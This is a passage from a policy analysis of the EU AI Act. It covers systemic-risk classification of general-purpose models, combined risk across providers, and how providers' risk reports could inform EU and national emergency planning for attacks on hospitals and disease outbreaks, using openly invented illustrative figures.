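The case for the exemption is that the company can examine the model itself. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The company can also keep one version for years, which would prevent unannounced updates like the one that caused the missed patients above. This is an advantage over a model that runs on somebody else's servers. But the company can't tell from the parameters whether the training data contained enough cases involving children,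 so it has to find that out through its own tests.

The exemption doesn't cover open models with systemic risk. Their providers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so they can't fix a bad risk assessment by changing the safeguards after release. They therefore need a larger safety margin before release.

The postponement of the high-risk rules affects every triage tool, whichever model it uses. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the delay is meant to allow time for harmonised standards and other support. This is reasonable, since companies would otherwise have to comply without knowing what the authorities will accept. In the meantime, the Medical Device Regulation still requires clinical evidence and, for software whose errors could seriously harm patients, certification by an outside body.

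Medical device law covers fundamental rights less fully. If the tool makes more mistakes with patients who speak through an interpreter, clinical tests might reveal this, but the AI Act doesn't yet require the company to look for discrimination. The gap could also outlast the delay, because the Act as adopted exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private hospital could keep using an older tool for longer.

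### Counting users and testing for harm

In October 2025, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. Two cover more than training compute and general ability. The studies represent their authors' views, not the Commission's.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Its main concern is bias. A chatbot that always argues mildly against AI regulation may barely affect one user, but it could shift public opinion if millions use it. The paper describes such harms as less severe than those of the most capable models but "almost certainly materialising right now".

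Under one proposal, every company that gives people access to a model would report its number of users each month, whether or not it developed the model. It would count the registered users, unregistered internet addresses and API customers that sent the model more than a set number of requests. The authority would then add up the figures for each model.

The proposal needs two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The second, perhaps in the millions of users, determines when a model's reach counts towards systemic risk. Nobody has the data to set either threshold yet, so reporting would start several months before any model faced new duties because of its reach.

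Röttger and colleagues reject download counts and surveys as measures of a model's use, since downloads don't measure use and most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Companies can count users, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's search function, but OpenAI's figure covers a service that can run on several models.

An API customer may serve a million people of its own, so the proposal would require that customer to report too, although this would count some people twice. Röttger and colleagues don't address whether the AI Act allows the authority to demand these reports. They also leave out critical settings such as healthcare, and people a model affects indirectly.

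That omission matters for triage. If 50 nurses use the tool at each of the 400 hospitals, the model's reach through these tools is 20,000 people. This doesn't include the emergency patients, who aren't counted as users, though the same hospitals treat 14.6 million of them a year (400 hospitals × 100 patients a day × 365 days).

Recital 111 suggests that a model can present systemic risk because of its reach alone, and Annex XIII lets the Commission consider reach when it designates a model. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a widely used model with modest capabilities could accept the model's designation and then argue that it has almost no systemic risks to assess.

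In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes combining a capability trigger with tests for particular harms. All general-purpose models would first go through fairly cheap tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a set level of ability would then face more expensive tests, for example on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Models intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis would also face these more expensive tests, regardless of their ability.

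This would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, including a small model built for hospitals. But it requires knowing the intended use, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer is building a triage tool. The harms Vanschoren lists for the second stage are also the wrong ones for triage, because a model that refuses every question about nerve gas could still overlook a patient with sepsis.

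Vanschoren acknowledges that the tests are immature. He cites a survey that found 144 safety evaluations, but many tests cover only a narrow aspect of safety, and questions written by language models can be unreliable. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. On AI Luminate, a benchmark of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, many models fail more than 10% of the time. Such a rate shows that a safeguard is weak, but it doesn't measure how much harm would result.

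### When acceptable risks add up

Even if every provider assesses its own model well, the total risk may be too high. In the invented ransomware example, expected harm was €80 million a year without AI and €156 million with an AI model that had no safeguards. Safeguards with a 74% chance of holding kept expected harm just within a limit of €100 million.

Now suppose ten providers offer equally capable models, each with safeguards that have a 74% chance of holding, and criminals try all ten. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is:

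0.74^10 ≈ 5%

Expected harm is then about €152 million (80 + 0.95 × 76), although each provider, looking only at its own model, has met the limit. To keep the total within €100 million, each provider's safeguards would need about a 97% chance of holding. If instead the same trick defeats either all ten models or none, the chance of the safeguards holding stays at 74% and the total stays within the limit. The real situation probably lies between these two cases, and no provider can tell where from its own tests.

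An authority couldn't find the total added harm by summing the providers' figures either. If each provider compared its unprotected model with a world without AI, each would report €76 million of added harm, and the sum would be €760 million. That is ten times too high, because all ten figures would count the same attacks by the same criminals on the same hospitals. If each provider instead assumed that the other nine models would remain available, each could report almost no added harm, and the sum would be close to zero.

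No article of the AI Act expressly requires an authority to make this calculation. Article 55 refers to systemic risks "at Union level", but it places the duty on each provider, and the Code's test of overall risk applies to a single model. The AI Office is the obvious candidate because it receives the Model Reports and can investigate systemic risks under Article 92. It has the power to assess the total, but no clear duty to. It would also have to work with evaluations that are hard to compare, as GovAI found for biological risk.

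The AI Office has started to build some of the expertise it would need. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the Office has set up a consortium of Capgemini, the consulting firm Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory to model emerging cyber risks, develop evaluation tools and assess models on demand. The consortium could also estimate how much all the available models together add to these risks, though ITPro doesn't mention this among its tasks.

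Older EU laws assign this kind of work. The Seveso III Directive requires authorities to identify groups of industrial plants where an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more severe, and requires the operators to exchange information. EFSA has assessed the combined effects of pesticide residues, since a person may eat safe amounts of several that act on the same organ. The equivalent for AI would be for the AI Office to set a common baseline, collect each provider's estimate against it, and test which safeguards fail together.

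## How can providers' risk models serve EU and national emergency planning?

Emergency planners have to prepare for attacks on hospitals whether or not an AI model helped cause them. A provider's risk model could help planners judge how often such attacks will happen and how many hospitals one group could hit at once. But the provider sends its Model Report to the AI Office, and other bodies do most emergency planning.

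### Who plans for large-scale harm?

Member states do most of the planning, based on their risk assessments under the Union Civil Protection Mechanism. They still report floods, extreme weather, nuclear accidents, drought and disease most often, according to the European Commission's *Advancing risk management and resilience-building in Europe* (2025). Countries are paying more attention to cyberattacks, and over a third use foresight methods to look for new risks. Most assessments still deal with one hazard at a time.

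The Commission has also worked with national experts and researchers on ten worst-case scenarios for the whole EU, which help it set targets for shared emergency equipment and teams. The scenarios include a severe pandemic, a terrorist attack, and extreme winter weather combined with a cyber incident. None has AI in its name, and the Commission keeps their content secret because it is sensitive.

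An AI model could still make at least those three scenarios more likely or more severe. Planners may therefore need better figures for their existing scenarios more than an eleventh scenario about AI. If AI raised the yearly chance of a regional hospital shutdown from 0.6% to 1.2%, that chance would pass the 1% cut-off in the EU's guidelines, and a country that had left the scenario out might have to add it.

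In March 2025, the Commission acknowledged in its *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) that the EU had no integrated assessment of risks, threats and their knock-on effects. The strategy calls for the first one by the end of 2026, according to EU Law Live's *Civil and Military Preparedness in the EU*. Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner for crisis management, said again in March 2026 that the assessment would appear that year. She also named AI's destabilising effects among the dangers Europe faces, according to TRT Haber's *AB krizlere hazırlıklılıkta toplumun tamamını sürece dahil etmeyi hedefliyor*.

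The Commission had apparently not published the assessment by early December. The preparedness package that Lahbib presented in November covered matters such as 72-hour emergency supplies and teaching children about disasters. EUbusiness' *EU issues guidelines on how Europeans can prepare for a crisis* (2026) does not mention the assessment, so it is unclear how much attention AI will get.

Two directives from 2022, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and NIS2, cover more specific kinds of harm. The first concerns essential services in 11 sectors, including energy, water and health. Member states had until January 2026 to assess the risks to these services and until July to identify the organisations that provide them. Those organisations have nine months from notification to assess their own risks, so many of the first assessments will be due in spring 2027. These assessments must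 cover natural and man-made risks, including hostile acts. The resilience directive doesn't mention AI, and it leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. A hospital may therefore plan for a server-room fire under one law and for ransomware under the other, although both would force it to cancel the same operations.

Regulation (EU) 2022/2371 covers serious cross-border threats to health, whether their origin is biological, chemical, environmental or unknown. It requires the EU and its member states to have preparedness plans. After an alert, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) or another EU agency can assess the threat. An outbreak caused with an AI model's help would come under this regulation, but the text refers to AI as a tool for analysing disease data, not as a source of danger.

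| Law or plan | Who assesses | How it treats AI |
|---|---|---|
| Union Civil Protection Mechanism | Member states; the Commission and national experts for EU-wide scenarios | No EU scenario named after AI, but several that AI could make worse |
| Preparedness Union Strategy | EU-wide assessment due by the end of 2026 | The commissioner lists AI among the dangers; the assessment has not appeared |
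| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Member states and the organisations they identify | Not mentioned, but could contribute to a man-made risk |
| Regulation on cross-border health threats | National health authorities, ECDC and other EU agencies | A tool for monitoring disease |

In July 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the civil protection law with a regulation that also covers health preparedness (*Impact Assessment Report*, 2025). This would suit biological scenarios, which require both hospital beds and emergency transport. But governments may not want the EU to do much more, since only eight member states advocate a stronger EU role in preparedness, according to the think tank BST Europe.

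### What each side knows

Suppose a region has six hospitals, each of which treats 70 emergency patients a day and can take 14 more in a crisis. These figures are again invented. If attackers shut one emergency department, the other five can take all of its patients. If they shut two in the same week, 140 patients a day need a place, but the remaining four hospitals can take only 56:

140 − 4 × 14 = 84 patients a day without a place

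That makes 588 patients over a week. A provider that counts each attack as €4 million of harm would rate two attacks as twice as bad as one, even though the region can manage one attack and two would be an emergency.

The provider can test whether a new AI model would let one group attack several hospitals at once, which the region doesn't know. Suppose that after a first successful attack, the chance of a second in the same region that week is 2% without AI and 10% with it. The expected number of patients without a place then rises from about 12 (2% of 588) to about 59 (10% of 588). The provider's tests support the change from 2% to 10%, and the region supplies the figure of 588. Police and intelligence services would have to estimate how many groups want to attack hospitals.

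The result could also change the provider's safeguards. If most of the harm comes from a second attack, the provider should look especially hard for users working on several hospitals' networks at once. It would have no reason to do so if its risk model treated all attacks alike.

A biological scenario has the same gap. Suppose that cases in an outbreak double every five days. There will be 8 times as many cases as at the start if laboratories recognise the outbreak after 15 days, and 32 times as many if they need 25. A provider can test whether its model would help someone cause an outbreak, but this fourfold difference depends on doctors and laboratories.

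The Commission found significant gaps in national authorities' own data on past disaster losses, and some countries have no single system for recording them. ENISA has found that cybercriminals use AI to write convincing phishing messages and find flaws faster. It wants authorities to share more intelligence, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI developments and geopolitical tensions are increasing cyber threats in the EU*.

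### What may the AI Office pass on?

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover information that a provider submits under Article 55. The Commission and the national authorities that apply the Act must protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security. They may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose.

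These rules still allow warnings, because under Article 78(4) confidentiality does not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission and the member states to exchange information and issue warnings. If a Model Report showed that a new AI model could help one group shut down many hospitals at once, the AI Office could probably alert health ministries, as long as it left out trade secrets and details that would help attackers. But Article 78(4) only preserves existing rights and duties, so any duty to share has to come from another rule.

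Three other rules come close:

- Article 75(3) of the AI Act, as adopted, requires the AI Office to supply relevant information within 30 days to a market surveillance authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. A civil protection authority can't use this route.
- The regulation on health threats requires national authorities or the Commission to raise an alert about an emerging threat that could cross borders and need a joint response. This fits an outbreak much better than a test result which suggests that an outbreak has become more likely.
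- The EU treaties require the Union and its member states to assist each other in carrying out their tasks. This duty is too general to determine who should receive which parts of a Model Report.

No rule therefore clearly obliges the AI Office to send a Model Report, or its conclusions, to health, cybersecurity or civil protection authorities. Sharing with the departments for health and civil protection should be easier, because they and the AI Office are all part of the Commission. The rule on deleting data suggests that even these departments would need a reason connected to the purpose for which the information was originally obtained. Planning for systemic risks to public health seems closely enough connected to that purpose, but the Commission should settle this in writing before an emergency.

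The Code's publication rules do little to help planners, who may get only a summary without the sensitive details, or nothing at all. Regional planners might learn from a summary that the provider had considered attacks on hospitals, but not that it estimated a 10% chance of a second attack. But the Code does not stop a provider from giving an authority a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement.

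A warning is also useless if nobody can receive it. The Commission recently recommended that countries plan and test how their national civil protection contact points would keep working during a disruption, but according to EUbusiness, the recommendation is not binding.

### The AI Office's hired expertise

The AI Office needs its own assessment of a risk before it can give planners useful information. In May 2025, the Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help with systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the six lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and socio-technical risks.

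The contractors do more than test AI models. The European Commission's tender description, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also includes workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds, as well as evaluation tools that only the Commission can use. This work could give the Office its first official risk model to compare with a provider's.

The consortium of Capgemini, Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory probably won the tender's cyber lot, since its tasks match the lot's. *Capgemini soll EU-Projekt zu KI-Risiken führen* (Hancock, 2026) reported the consortium's selection on 5 November. According to ITPro, the consortium aims to standardise tests of how well AI models find software flaws and carry out attacks.

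Another consortium, led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its members include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio. SecureBio will spend three years supplying biological evaluations, developing new ones and comparing AI models with human experts (SecureBio, 2026).

This is not much money for the task. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, which encouraged organisations to apply for such contracts, put this lot at €1.8 million. Over three years, that is €600,000 a year, shared by six organisations. If a specialist costs €120,000 a year, the annual sum would pay for five specialists and leave nothing for laboratories or computing power.

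ITPro also speculated, without citing an official source, that the cyber programme could lead to mandatory audits before providers release their most capable models. The European Commission's tender notice refers to existing powers under the AI Act to monitor compliance, evaluate models and request corrective measures. The Commission plans an EU capacity for evaluating AI models from 2027, which would support independent evaluations before release, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026). Supporting these evaluations would not make them a condition of release, and compulsory audits for every provider would probably require a change in the law.

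The tender is for enforcement, so the contractors' scenarios may never reach emergency planners unless the AI Office decides to share them. The Office could start with the scenarios' consequences, which the region needs to know in order to plan beds and ambulances.

### Letting defenders test the models

Authorities could also learn about an AI model by using it. In July 2026, the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The Commission and ENISA are due to set conditions for access to advanced AI for cybersecurity by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*. InfoCom reports that the conditions would cover national authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

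ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also due to build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments. They would share what they learn about using AI safely with sectors including health and energy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. If hospitals could use the platform to test AI models on copies of their own networks, they would learn how the models perform there. No Model Report contains this information, because the provider has never seen those networks. Hospitals would still need the provider's estimate of how often criminals get past a model's safeguards.

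The EU's AI cybersecurity plan depends heavily on companies' cooperation. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) says that the plan consists mostly of recommendations and that the EU is relying on negotiated access to US models such as Anthropic's Mythos. A provider could offer access to a national cybersecurity agency but refuse it to a regional hospital group.

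### A shared library of scenarios

Jackson and colleagues suggest that groups of risk modellers could share reusable parts, such as standard lists of attackers' steps. MITRE ATT&CK already provides such a list for cyberattacks, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological and chemical risks, manipulation or loss of control. They proposed this for risk modellers, but emergency planners could use these parts too if they also described what happens after an attack.

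One entry might describe the closure of two of a region's six emergency departments for seven days. Each provider would estimate how much its AI model changes the chance of this, using the same baseline as the others. The authorities would supply the number of patients, spare beds and recovery times. Providers' estimates would then be easier to compare, and a region could replace the library's typical hospital with one of its own.

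Most planners don't need detailed attack paths, which would also help criminals. A region needs the same number of hospital beds after a cyberattack whether the attackers used a phishing email or a software flaw. A biological scenario could begin with patients in three countries who have an unexplained illness, without naming the pathogen or saying how it was obtained. Laboratories that have to prepare tests would need more detail, which they could receive separately.

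Confidentiality also limits providers, who can't build on the Commission's ten secret scenarios. The Commission could publish shortened versions that leave out weaknesses in national defences. It expects to revise the scenarios and add new ones, so it could invite providers to contribute.

A library could also lead all providers to make the same mistake. If it assumed that hospitals recover in a week when most need a month, every provider would underestimate the harm. Providers might also stop looking for scenarios that aren't in the library. It should therefore be a minimum, and providers should still have to search for other risks, as the Code already requires.

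### Which authority needs which details?

Tiered disclosure could also work for emergency planning. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop participants would have set the tiers by security clearance and legal mandate, but the AI Office could also consider what each recipient can do with the information. A regional health authority needs to know how many hospitals attackers could disable at once, and for how long. A national cybersecurity agency also needs to know which kinds of attack the AI model is good at, so that it can tell hospitals what to fix first.

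Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose the AI Office sent full Model Reports to three authorities in each of the 27 member states, and each authority had a 1% chance of a leak per year. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be:

1 − 0.99^81 ≈ 56%

With five recipients, it would be about 5%. Providers that expected 81 authorities to read their reports would probably also be less open about their doubts.

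But a small circle can exclude people who have to act, such as hospital managers, who rarely have security clearance. The AI Office could write short notes for them that draw on several Model Reports and leave out the providers' names and methods. A note might advise regions to prepare for losing two emergency departments in the same week instead of one. Such a note would be much safer to circulate than a Model Report, and more useful to managers who have to find beds for patients.

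Jackson and colleagues see a need for both an independent reporting channel and an AI information sharing and analysis centre, which would be a neutral store of information about risks. The centre could warn hospitals quickly, but it couldn't compel companies to share anything, and its collection of dangerous findings would attract hackers. It would therefore work better as an addition to the AI Office's reports than as a replacement for them.

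### One forecast or several?

A body that combined several risk models could save 27 governments from each interpreting the same Model Reports. The usual comparison is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But emergency planners most need the upper range of projections, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the panel's reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to that range.

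Suppose three risk models put the chance of a second hospital attack at 5%, 10% and 30%, and a region has decided to keep a field hospital ready if the chance is at least 20%. If a body published only the average, 15%, the region would not keep the field hospital ready. If it published all three figures and explained why they differ, the region could check whether its own hospitals resembled those in the model that gave 30%.

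Jackson and colleagues also argue that different decisions may need different risk models. A provider's risk model might show whether an AI model is too dangerous to release, but not how long hospitals would stay closed. The body would therefore have to do some of its own modelling, using data from national authorities. Governments would be less likely to resist the body if it published ranges and let each country decide how many hospital beds to keep free.

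Exercises would be a cheap way to test whether providers' risk models help emergency planners. The EU finished its latest large crisis exercise, which simulated cross-border hybrid threats, on 20 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU concludes major crisis drill tackling hybrid threats, NATO coordination testing*, 2026). In a future exercise, organisers could give providers and hospital planners an invented attack and ask them to estimate the harm, first separately and then together. The organisers would not need to read any Model Reports, and they would see which missing figures changed the plans most.
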